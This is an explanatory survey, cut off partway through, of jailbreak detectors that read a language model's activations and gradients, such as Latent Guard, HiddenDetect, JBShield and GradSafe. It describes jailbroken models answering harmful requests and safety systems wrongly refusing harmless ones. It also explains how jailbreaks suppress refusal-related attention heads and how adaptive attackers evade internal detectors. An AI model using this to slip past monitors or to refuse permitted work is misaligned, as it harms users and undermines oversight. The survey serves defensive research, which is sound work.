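# Detecting jailbreak attempts from a language model's own activations and gradients

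## What the detectors read and how they are judged

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a strategy for writing prompts, that gets a large language model to give harmful help its developer has trained it to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines the term by the attacker's aim of getting around a model's safeguards to extract harmful information. Jailbreak detection tries to spot such prompts so that the model's operator can block the exchange or look at it more closely. Earlier detectors read the words of the conversation. A newer group reads numbers that the model computes while it processes those words. These numbers often differ between harmful and harmless requests, even when a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing.

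### Tokens, layers, activations and gradients

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its position in a fixed vocabulary. For example, "thanks for all the" might become 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224 (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2024). The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. These vectors pass through a stack of layers.

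Nearly all current models are transformers, the design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as standard for large language models. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network processes each token's vector on its own. The layer adds what both parts produce to the vector that came in. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write this as

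$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

where $h_t^{l}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, and the other two terms are the contributions of attention and of the small network. This vector is the activation, or hidden state, of that token at that layer. Because attention gathers information from everything earlier in the text, the activation at the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt. From the last layer's activation there, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. One trip through the layers is a forward pass, and it produces a great many numbers. With 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, each token has about 188,000.

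What a layer does depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that stay fixed after training. To train a model, developers define a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from a desired text. They then compute the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss would change as each parameter changes, and use it to adjust the parameters. A detector can compute the gradient for an incoming prompt without changing the parameters, and treat it as a kind of fingerprint of the prompt.

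### Why refusal training leaves a gap

Detectors are needed because refusal training sometimes fails. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google DeepMind, judge that current training techniques are not robust enough to prevent this. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, recount two explanations from earlier work. The first is that what the model learned to do from its training data conflicts with the goals that safety teams impose afterwards. The second is that refusal does not generalise, so the model refuses the kinds of request that safety training covered but answers others that are just as harmful. Attackers also keep finding new strategies. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study that sorted jailbreaks into 21 categories. Such a group of prompts with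 a common strategy is called a jailbreak family.

Neither explanation settles what happens inside the model when a jailbreak succeeds. The prompt may disguise the request so well that the model processes it like a harmless one, in which case internal signals would be useless for detection. Or the activations may still contain signs of harm even though the model doesn't refuse.

Zhao and colleagues examined how three openly released chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent harmfulness and refusal. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the complete prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds a few formatting tokens. At each point they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the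 activations for harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the instruction, these requests mostly grouped with others of the same harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they grouped instead by whether the model answered or refused.

Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction in activation space. Activations at the end of the instruction give a harmfulness direction, and those at the end of the prompt give a refusal direction. On Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, which means they are nearly at right angles.

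A pattern like this could be a by-product that doesn't affect how the model treats a request, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They appended a question to harmless instructions, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model start to answer "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is fairly good evidence that the harmfulness direction influences how the model assesses a request, and that the refusal direction has more to do with the form of the reply.

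Several kinds of jailbreak lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high in some of the prompts. But some persuasion prompts pushed the harmfulness signal itself to the harmless side, and a detector that relied on this signal alone would miss them. *HARC* (2026) also reports separate harmfulness and refusal directions, with the same structure in five model families, and finds that in Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis, that certain jailbreaks succeed by exploiting this gap.

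Saying that a model "registers" harm in a request it answers means only that its activations are roughly where those of harmful requests usually are. That is enough for a detector, provided the pattern also holds for jailbreaks that nobody has collected yet.

### Three places to look, and who can look there

The text of a conversation is the easiest signal to obtain. Anyone who can see it can run a text-based detector, including a company that rents access to somebody else's model. One such detector is an external classifier, a separate model that judges whether text is harmful. Developers have openly released some of these as guard models. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, trained BERT, a small, older language model, to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Perplexity filters instead flag prompts to which a language model assigns low probability.

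One drawback is that checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost, as Kramár and colleagues point out. Another is that a jailbreak can keep the harmful intent while changing the wording beyond what the classifier learned to recognise. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field that general-purpose moderation filters may miss the subtler strategies.

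Reading activations takes very little extra computation because the model has to compute them anyway. The simplest detector, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for the 46-layer model size mentioned above. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

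Gradients take more computation to obtain than activations because they require a backward pass, which runs through the layers in reverse and is not needed to answer a user. In return, they provide different information about the prompt. GradSafe, one of the detectors in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, relies on the finding that unsafe prompts share characteristic gradient patterns on a subset of the parameters.

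Reading either internal signal, activations or gradients, requires control over the machine that runs the model. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet sends and receives only text. The activations stay on the provider's servers, and computing a gradient requires access to the weights. For a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, only the company or a partner it authorizes has this access. When the weights are openly released, anyone with enough hardware can read all three signals, so university groups run their experiments on models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. This openness also helps attackers, who can study an open model's activations as closely as its defenders can.

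### Thresholds, error rates and shifting data

Whatever it reads, nearly every detector produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the detector flags the input. That cut-off is the threshold. Two rates describe what happens there:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful inputs flagged}}{\text{all harmful inputs}}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless inputs flagged}}{\text{all harmless inputs}}$$

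Recall is also called the true-positive rate, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false-positive rate but never reduce either, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set the threshold by limiting the rate of false alarms. They score a collection of harmless prompts and choose the threshold so that only the permitted share scores above it, such as ten out of 1,000 for a limit of 1%. Kramár and colleagues instead assign a weight to each type of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are so rare, while a false alarm on a harmless question that resembles an attack counts less than a missed attack.

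Both methods assume that the prompts used to set the threshold resemble those that arrive later. This assumption fails under distribution shift, for example when users paste in documents far longer than anything in the training data or spread a request over many turns. False alarms can then become much more common. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector to flag 5% of the prompts in a curated collection of harmless instructions, and it then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

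An adaptive attacker knows of the detector, or can query it, and adjusts the attack until it gets past, deliberately causing a distribution shift. The attacker's knowledge and access matter greatly, and *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks partly on that basis. An attacker who holds the weights and the detector can compute the score of every draft, while one who can only send prompts has to infer it from what gets through. Many published tests include no adaptive attacker. Tehabsim and colleagues, for instance, say that they use published jailbreaks unchanged, and point to earlier work in which attackers who knew of an internal detector learned to evade it. Results from tests without adaptive attackers are best read as upper limits on how well a detector would do against a determined opponent.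 Companies come closer to the real situation with red-teaming, in which they authorise people to attack the system to find its weaknesses.

### One million prompts

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with a single number, the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It is also the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC is attractive because researchers can compute it without choosing a threshold. An operator, however, has to choose one, and that choice determines the detector's recall and false-positive rate in use.

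Suppose that a service receives one million prompts, that 100 of them are harmful, and that the detector has a recall of 90%.

| False-positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |

At the higher rate, a person reviewing the flagged prompts has to read about 112 of them for each harmful one, compared with six or seven at the lower rate. A real system can achieve the lower rate of 0.05%, since Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's detector flagged that share of all queries during a month-long trial on live traffic. Their count includes any correct flags, so with harmful prompts this rare, the false-positive rate could have been at most about 0.05%.

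The AUROC barely reflects the difference between the two rows. False-positive rates from 0 to 1% occupy one hundredth of the plot's width, so differences there can change the area by at most 0.01. For example, one detector might reach 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.05% and stay at that level up to 1%, while another catches nothing until 1%, then jumps to 90% and follows the same curve from there. Their areas differ by 0.9 × 0.0095, or less than 0.009. If the better detector has an AUROC of 0.950, the worse one has 0.941. Most readers would consider those scores equivalent, but the better detector raises 500 false flags to catch the same 90 prompts for which the worse one raises 10,000.

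The AUROC also does not depend on how rare attacks are, because it compares one harmful input with one harmless input at a time. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates how often interventions are correct for a defence against deception that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. The share is 47.6% when one interaction in 100 is an attack, but 0.9% when one in 10,000 is, although the AUROC is the same in both cases.

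Tested detectors behave much the same way. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the cases were attacks. The BERT classifier of Hawkins and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.997 on known jailbreak types, but its accuracy of 98.4% and recall of 98.3% imply a false-positive rate of roughly 1.5%, which would mean about 15,000 false flags in the million prompts above. Among internal detectors, Tehabsim and colleagues found one that averaged an AUROC of 0.962 over twelve jailbreak families on Llama-3-8B. With its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught an average of 17.4% of the prompts in each family.

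## Latent Guard, HiddenDetect and JBShield: scoring a prompt against known directions

The simplest detectors need two small sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The builder runs both sets through the model, finds a direction in activation space that separates them, and measures where each new prompt falls along that direction. Latent Guard, HiddenDetect and JBShield are variations on this method. They differ in how they find the direction, where they read the activations, and how they handle jailbreaks, which can push a prompt's activations back towards the harmless side.

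### From two averages to a score

Let $h(x)$ be the activation of prompt $x$ at one layer and one token. Averaging it over the harmful prompts gives $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$, and averaging it over the harmless ones gives $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$. The difference-in-means direction is one average minus the other, scaled to a length of 1, and the projection score of a new prompt is its dot product with that direction:

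$$\hat v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad p(x) = h(x)\cdot \hat v$$

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts have the activations (4, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 3), which average (3, 2, 2). Two harmless prompts have (0, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0), which average (1, 0, 1). The difference between the averages is (2, 2, 1), which has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the direction is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The harmful prompts score 4.33 and 3.67 and the harmless ones 0.67 and 1.33, so a reasonable threshold is 2.5, halfway between the group averages. A new prompt at (2, 3, 0) scores (4 + 6 + 0)/3 = 3.33, so the detector flags it.

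The projection score doesn't depend on the part of a prompt's vector at right angles to the direction. The prompts at (2, 3, 0) and (7, −2, 0) both score 3.33, although they are far apart. The three detectors in this section instead use cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the vector's length and so measures only the angle between the vector and the direction. The first prompt then scores 0.92 and the second 0.46.

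The best-known direction in this field is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues (2024) found by applying difference-in-means to requests that chat models refuse and requests that they answer. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) summarises the method as averaging the activations near the end of the prompt for each set of requests, subtracting one average from the other, choosing the layer that works best on a validation set, and normalising the result. Arditi and colleagues found that removing this single direction from the activations stopped models from refusing. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) says their work covered 13 chat models and credits it with showing that GCG, a widely studied jailbreak family, suppresses the signal along the refusal direction.

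If a jailbreak works by lowering the signal along the refusal direction, a detector that uses only that signal will tend to miss the jailbreaks that succeed.

### Reading the activations where the instruction ends

Zhao and colleagues reported in July 2025 that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, which offers a way round this problem. They first found that models refused far fewer of the same harmful requests when the formatting tokens after the user's instruction were left out. The refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3, from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2. Since the instructions had not changed, refusal must depend partly on what the model computes at the formatting tokens.

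They therefore compared the end of the instruction, where activations group mainly by whether the request is harmful, with the end of the prompt, where activations group by whether the model refuses. They also checked neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the instruction was the only position where, in all three models, harmful requests that were answered fell on the harmful side and harmless requests that were refused fell on the harmless side.

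The two signals are still connected. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to the activations of harmless requests raised the refusal rate to as much as 94%, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on Llama 2 and Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues speculate that the model uses the harmfulness signal when it refuses, but that the signal alone is not always enough to cause a refusal.

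If that is right, a jailbreak can succeed by breaking the link between the two, so that the refusal signal drops while the harmfulness signal stays high. A detector that reads the end of the instruction measures the harmfulness signal before the link breaks, but it can still fail. The jailbreak's wording is part of the instruction, so it also influences the activation at the instruction's last token. The persuasion prompts that lowered the harmfulness signal show that this influence can be large enough to matter.

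### Latent Guard beside a guard model

Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built on this finding, uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. At every layer $l$ it stores the average activation of each group at the last token of the instruction. For a new prompt it computes

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l(x),\, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^l(x),\, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

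where $L$ is the number of layers. A positive result means that the prompt is closer in angle to the harmful average, and the detector flags it. This is a close relative of the projection score: each bracket equals the dot product of the prompt's activation, scaled to length 1, with the difference between the two averages, also scaled to length 1. The score is ready before the model writes its first word.

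Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. They used only jailbreaks that had succeeded against the model under test, so Llama Guard 3 was tested on a different set of prompts for each model. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly.

| Model | Detector | Suffix jailbreaks | Persuasion jailbreaks | Template jailbreaks | Harmful requests the model answered | Harmless requests the model refused |
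|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 45.5 | 84.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 37.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 54.6 | 91.6 |

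Latent Guard's largest advantage is on persuasion prompts, although it still misses between a quarter and three fifths of them. On template jailbreaks for Qwen2, it does worse than the guard model, detecting 53.5% against 91.4%. The last column shows false alarms on requests from XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions with alarming words in them. Latent Guard wrongly flagged between 0% and 21.5% of those that the models had refused. That is encouraging on a hard set, but the set isn't a sample of ordinary traffic.

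Zhao and colleagues also tested both detectors on ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations between users and chatbots, and Latent Guard did badly. Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the safe ones. On Llama 3, Latent Guard caught only 31.7% and wrongly flagged 16.5%. On Llama 2, it caught 72.7% but wrongly flagged 64.7% of the safe prompts, too many for practical use.

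The likely reason is that 200 examples cover too few kinds of harm. When Zhao and colleagues extracted a separate harmfulness direction for each risk category on Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the others, compared with 0.89 for the same category's refusal direction. A single harmfulness direction averaged over all categories can therefore fit a category poorly if the examples left it out.

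Results on a moderation dataset from OpenAI fit this explanation. On Qwen2, Latent Guard recognised 21.5% of the sexual content, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. After Zhao and colleagues added about 50 examples from the category, Latent Guard recognised 94.1%. The other categories improved similarly. These figures cover only harmful content, so they don't show how many extra false alarms the additions caused. Still, an operator can fix such a gap in minutes, while a guard model would need further training.

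To test the detector against people who can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models then began to answer harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. Latent Guard would therefore still flag them, at least after narrow fine-tuning like this, which did not target the detector.

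### HiddenDetect: a direction made of words

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the refusal direction in *HiddenDetect* from vocabulary instead of average activations. They made the detector for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text and, they note, are easier to manipulate than text-only models.

The construction relies on the model's last step in choosing the next token, which is to multiply the final activation by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a middle layer's activation by the same matrix roughly shows which words the model would produce if its output came directly from that layer.

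Jiang and colleagues gave the model harmful pairs of images and text and collected the words that occurred most often in its refusals, such as "sorry", "unable" and "cannot". They then inspected the five top-scoring tokens at every layer, added any refusal words that were missing, and repeated this until few new ones turned up. The refusal vector $r$ has one entry per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for everything else. At layer $l$ the signal is

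$$F_l = \cos(W h_l,\, r)$$

where $h_l$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt and $W$ stands for the unembedding matrix.

If the vocabulary had only four words, "sorry", "cannot", "sure" and "the", $r$ would be (1, 1, 0, 0). If a middle layer gives these words the scores 3, 2, 0 and 1, their cosine similarity with $r$ is 0.94. If a jailbreak changes the scores to 1, 1, 3 and 1, the similarity drops to 0.41.

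To choose which layers to use, Jiang and colleagues compute the difference between the average $F_l$ of a few unsafe prompts and that of a few safe ones. This gap tends to grow in the middle layers and shrink towards the end. They use the range from the first to the last layer at which the gap is larger than at the final layer. A prompt's score is the area under its curve of $F_l$ across that range, and the detector flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

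Using several layers helps because jailbreaks delay the refusal signal. Jiang and colleagues found that the signal peaks in later layers for jailbreaks than for direct requests, and later still when the jailbreak includes a generated image. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later. A detector that adds up the signal across many layers can pick it up even when it arrives too late to produce a refusal. But the signal is also weaker throughout for jailbreaks, which makes them harder to detect than direct requests.

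Jiang and colleagues report AUROCs for HiddenDetect on four datasets, two of text and two with images. Of the seven methods they compared it with, the gradient-based detector GradSafe came closest on average.

| Model | XSTest (text) | FigTxt (text) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigImg (images) | HiddenDetect, average | GradSafe, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
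| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

HiddenDetect leads by more than 0.1 on each model. Of its two text results, the one on XSTest is weaker in every row, as one would expect from a detector that looks for signs of refusal. It uses activations from the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that harmless requests the model wrongly refuses produce activations similar to those of harmful ones. Tehabsim and colleagues later examined how often HiddenDetect raises false alarms on real traffic.

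### JBShield: a flag that needs two signals

Latent Guard and HiddenDetect each measure one signal, harm for Latent Guard and refusal for HiddenDetect. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signal, the change that a jailbreak makes to the activations. It calls the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts the toxic concept, and the difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests the jailbreak concept. A jailbreak should show both concepts. A plain harmful request should show only the toxic concept, and the model will usually refuse it without the help of a detector.

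The detector needs a calibration set of $N$ harmless prompts, $N$ harmful ones and $N$ jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues first choose a layer for each concept. For the toxic concept, they compute the average cosine similarity between harmful and harmless prompts at every layer and take the layer where it is lowest, since the two groups differ most in angle there. They choose the layer for the jailbreak concept in the same way, using jailbreaks and plain harmful requests.

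They then pair harmful and harmless prompts at random and subtract one prompt's last-token activation from the other's. Each difference becomes a row of the difference matrix $D$. They extract the top singular vector of $D$, which is the unit vector $v$ that maximizes $\lVert Dv \rVert^2$, the sum of the rows' squared projections onto $v$. This vector accounts for more of the differences than any other single direction.

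This direction often resembles the difference-in-means direction, but it also depends on how the prompts are paired and how they vary within each group. In the earlier four-prompt example, pairing (4, 2, 1) with (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 3) with (0, 0, 2) gives two identical rows of (2, 2, 1), so the top singular vector is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), as before. Swapping the pairs gives the rows (4, 2, −1) and (0, 2, 3), and the top singular vector becomes about (0.86, 0.49, −0.14), which has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the original direction. The difference between the averages is the same for both pairings. The choice of pairing should matter less with 30 pairs than with two.

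With the toxic direction $v_t$ and the jailbreak direction $v_j$ in hand, the detector scores a new prompt twice:

$$s_t = \cos\big(h_t(x) - \mu_{\text{harmless}},\, v_t\big), \qquad s_j = \cos\big(h_j(x) - \mu_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j\big)$$

Here $h_t$ and $h_j$ are the prompt's activations at the two chosen layers, and each average is taken at the same layer as the activation beside it. The detector flags the prompt only if both $s_t$ and $s_j$ reach their thresholds.

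Both scores depend only on the direction in which a prompt differs from an average, not on its distance from that average. In the three-dimensional example, a prompt at (1.2, 0.2, 1.1) is only 0.3 from the harmless average, and its projection score of 1.3 is well below the threshold of 2.5. But it lies exactly in the toxic direction from that average, so its toxic score is 1, the maximum. Such perfect alignment is unlikely with thousands of dimensions, but the toxic score alone can't distinguish weak signs of harm from strong ones.

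Zhang and colleagues set each threshold to the value that maximises recall minus the false-positive rate on the calibration prompts, a criterion known as Youden's J. This gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of the false-positive rate. In the earlier example of a million prompts with 100 attacks, one point of recall is a single attack, while one point of the false-positive rate is about 10,000 harmless prompts. An operator would need a much stricter threshold than this rule tends to produce.

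Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on five open models and nine jailbreak families, using 32,600 jailbreak prompts. With 30 jailbreaks for calibration, it averaged an accuracy of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so an F1 of 0.94 on a test set rich in jailbreaks doesn't apply to a service where attacks are rare. The harmless prompts were 850 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with no set of harmless questions that sound alarming.

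Accuracy also varied widely between families, which the averages don't show. On Mistral-7B with 30 calibration prompts of each kind, it was at least 0.97 for six of the nine families and between 0.82 and 0.84 for the other three (PAIR, DrAttack and jailbreaks that users had shared on social media). With only ten prompts of each kind, the detector hardly worked on PAIR, with an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.18. More calibration data didn't always help. Going from ten prompts to 50 lowered accuracy from 0.87 to 0.78 on DrAttack and from 0.90 to 0.81 on the social media prompts. Perhaps these families are too varied for one direction to describe.

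To interpret the directions, Zhang and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens most associated with each one. On Mistral-7B, the toxic direction is associated with "caution" and "warning", whether it comes from plain harmful requests or from GCG and PAIR jailbreaks. The jailbreak direction for PAIR is associated with "yes" and "sure". They conclude that the model still recognises harm in jailbreaks, but that the jailbreak concept overrides it. The evidence for this is mixed. The toxic direction for Puzzler jailbreaks is associated with fragments such as "bekan" and "pdata", and the one for Base64-encoded jailbreaks with "decode" and "base". Those directions separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts well, but they may do so by detecting the unusual form of the text.

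The more serious objection, raised by Derya and Sunar, is that Zhang and colleagues calibrate the jailbreak direction and its layer separately for each jailbreak family. The detector implicitly assumes that the defender already knows which family an incoming prompt belongs to. An operator could run one version per known family and flag a prompt if any of them fires, but each extra version would add to the risk of false alarms, and a new family would still have no version. The 0.95 therefore measures how well JBShield recognises kinds of attack that the defender already has examples of. Derya and Sunar also retested JBShield against an attacker who knows how it works, and found that it was not robust.

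When JBShield flags a prompt, its second component adds the toxic direction to the model's activations and subtracts the jailbreak direction, so that the model writes its own safe reply instead of returning a fixed refusal. Zhang and colleagues report that this lowered the attacks' average success rate from 61% to 2%.

### Why the harm signal can outlast a successful jailbreak

All three detectors depend on a jailbreak leaving some trace of harm or refusal in the activations. Yin and colleagues looked for the reason in individual attention heads. Each layer has many heads that work in parallel, 32 in Llama-3-8B. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way and adds a vector to the activation. Because these vectors add up, one can estimate how much each head contributes to the refusal signal in the middle layers.

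Yin and colleagues took the refusal direction at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and layer 14 of Llama-2-7B and traced it back through the weights of earlier attention heads. They then measured each head's contribution on harmless requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on jailbreak versions of those harmful requests, which the model answered. About 10,000 attempts yielded only 176 pairs on Llama 3 and 378 on Llama 2 in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak.

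Of the 416 attention heads examined in Llama 3, 80 distinguished harmful from harmless requests and behaved much the same under attack. Another 21 contributed less to the refusal signal under attack, and 17 contributed more. The weakened heads were mostly in the first four layers and the strengthened ones in layers 5 to 12. Llama 2 had a similar pattern, with 43 stable heads, 20 weakened and 19 strengthened.

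To test whether the weakened heads matter for refusal, Yin and colleagues reduced their contribution while the model processed plain harmful requests. Llama 3, which had answered almost none of these requests, then answered 99.5% of them, compared with 4.0% when randomly chosen heads were suppressed instead. For Llama 2, the figures were 83.7% and 10.2%. Suppressing a few early heads is therefore enough to prevent most refusals, although Yin and colleagues don't claim that real jailbreaks work only in this way.

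They also traced the effect to individual tokens. The tokens of the harmful request influenced the weakened and strengthened heads about equally. The tokens that the jailbreak added pushed the weakened heads about 1.5 standard deviations below the harmless level and the strengthened heads about 1.5 above it. So a jailbreak can disable the heads that refusal depends on without disabling the others, and a detector that reads the middle layers still finds a signal. This also means that some of the surviving signal is a reaction to the jailbreak's wrapping rather than to the harmful request inside it. That helps catch known attacks but could cause false alarms on harmless prompts with similar wrapping.

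The signal survives successful jailbreaks, but it is weaker. Yin and colleagues measured its average strength across the middle layers, counting positive and negative contributions alike. Between plain harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, it fell from 0.0086 to 0.0062 on Llama 3 (28%) and from 0.397 to 0.222 on Llama 2 (44%). When they also suppressed the strengthened heads, it fell by a further 14% on Llama 3 and 18% on Llama 2. Those heads evidently support the signal, but most of it comes from elsewhere. The analysis leaves out the small neural networks that make up the other part of each layer, which may well contribute.

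Yin and colleagues turned the finding into a detector that uses all heads that separate harmful from harmless requests well, regardless of how a jailbreak affects those heads. It projects each head's output onto the refusal direction, expresses the result in standard deviations from the average for harmless requests, and takes the mean of the highest values. They call it training-free because it changes no weights, but for each model they tuned the threshold and the number of values to average.

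The detector was tested on ten datasets, weighted by size, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. It scored 0.888 on Llama-3-8B. Among the guard models, WildGuard scored 0.880, Qwen3Guard 0.877, Llama Guard 4 0.666 and Llama Guard 3 0.599. The detector's narrow lead over WildGuard comes mostly from ToxicChat, where it scored 0.804 and WildGuard 0.707. WildGuard scored higher on all three jailbreak collections. The result also depends on which model's activations the detector reads. On the other six models in the comparison, it scored between 0.752 and 0.860, below both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard.

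The most important comparison for an operator may be on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless prompts that safety systems often refuse by mistake. Llama-3-8B on its own let 32.9% of them through. Yin and colleagues' detector let through 41.8%, more than either of the other training-free methods tested, but it still flagged the remaining 58.2%.

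## GradSafe and Gradient Cuff: reading gradients instead of activations

Latent Guard, HiddenDetect and JBShield compare a prompt's activations with a stored direction. GradSafe compares gradients instead. It computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make the reply "Sure" more likely, and checks whether that change resembles the one for known harmful prompts. Gradient Cuff uses a different gradient, which measures how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt is altered slightly.

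### What it would take to make the model reply "Sure"

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, attach the reply "Sure" to each prompt $x$ and compute the model's loss on that reply:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log P_\theta(\text{Sure} \mid x)$$

The loss is high when the model gives "Sure" a low probability, so moving the parameters $\theta$ a small step against the loss gradient would make "Sure" more likely. GradSafe computes this gradient but doesn't update the parameters.

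Safety training teaches a chat model not to begin its answer to a harmful request with agreement. Making "Sure" a likely first word after such a request means undoing some of that training, and Xie and colleagues conjecture that this changes certain parameters similarly whatever the request is about. A harmless request has no trained refusal to undo, so the gradient depends on other things.

The GradSafe paper tested whether the detector depends on safety training by running it on a version of Llama 2 without that training. On XSTest, the detector's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was 0.936 with the chat model but only 0.574 with the version without safety training, so it does seem to depend on that training. Random guessing would score about 0.44, the share of XSTest prompts that are harmful. With the chat model, replacing the reply "Sure" with "I'm sorry" lowered the score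 only to 0.914, while the neutral reply "I" lowered it to 0.687. So the reply has to relate to refusal, but it doesn't have to express agreement.

### From four reference prompts to a score

GradSafe needs only two harmful and two harmless reference prompts, including a harmless one that asks how to make a cake. The gradient for each prompt contains one matrix for each weight matrix in the model. Xie and colleagues split every gradient matrix into rows and, separately, into columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

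For each slice $i$, they average the gradients of the two harmful prompts to get a reference $r_i$. They then compute the cosine similarity of all four prompts' gradients $g_i$ with this reference and take the difference between the two groups:

$$\text{gap}_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \,\in\, \text{harmful}} \cos\big(g_i(x), r_i\big) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x \,\in\, \text{harmless}} \cos\big(g_i(x), r_i\big)$$

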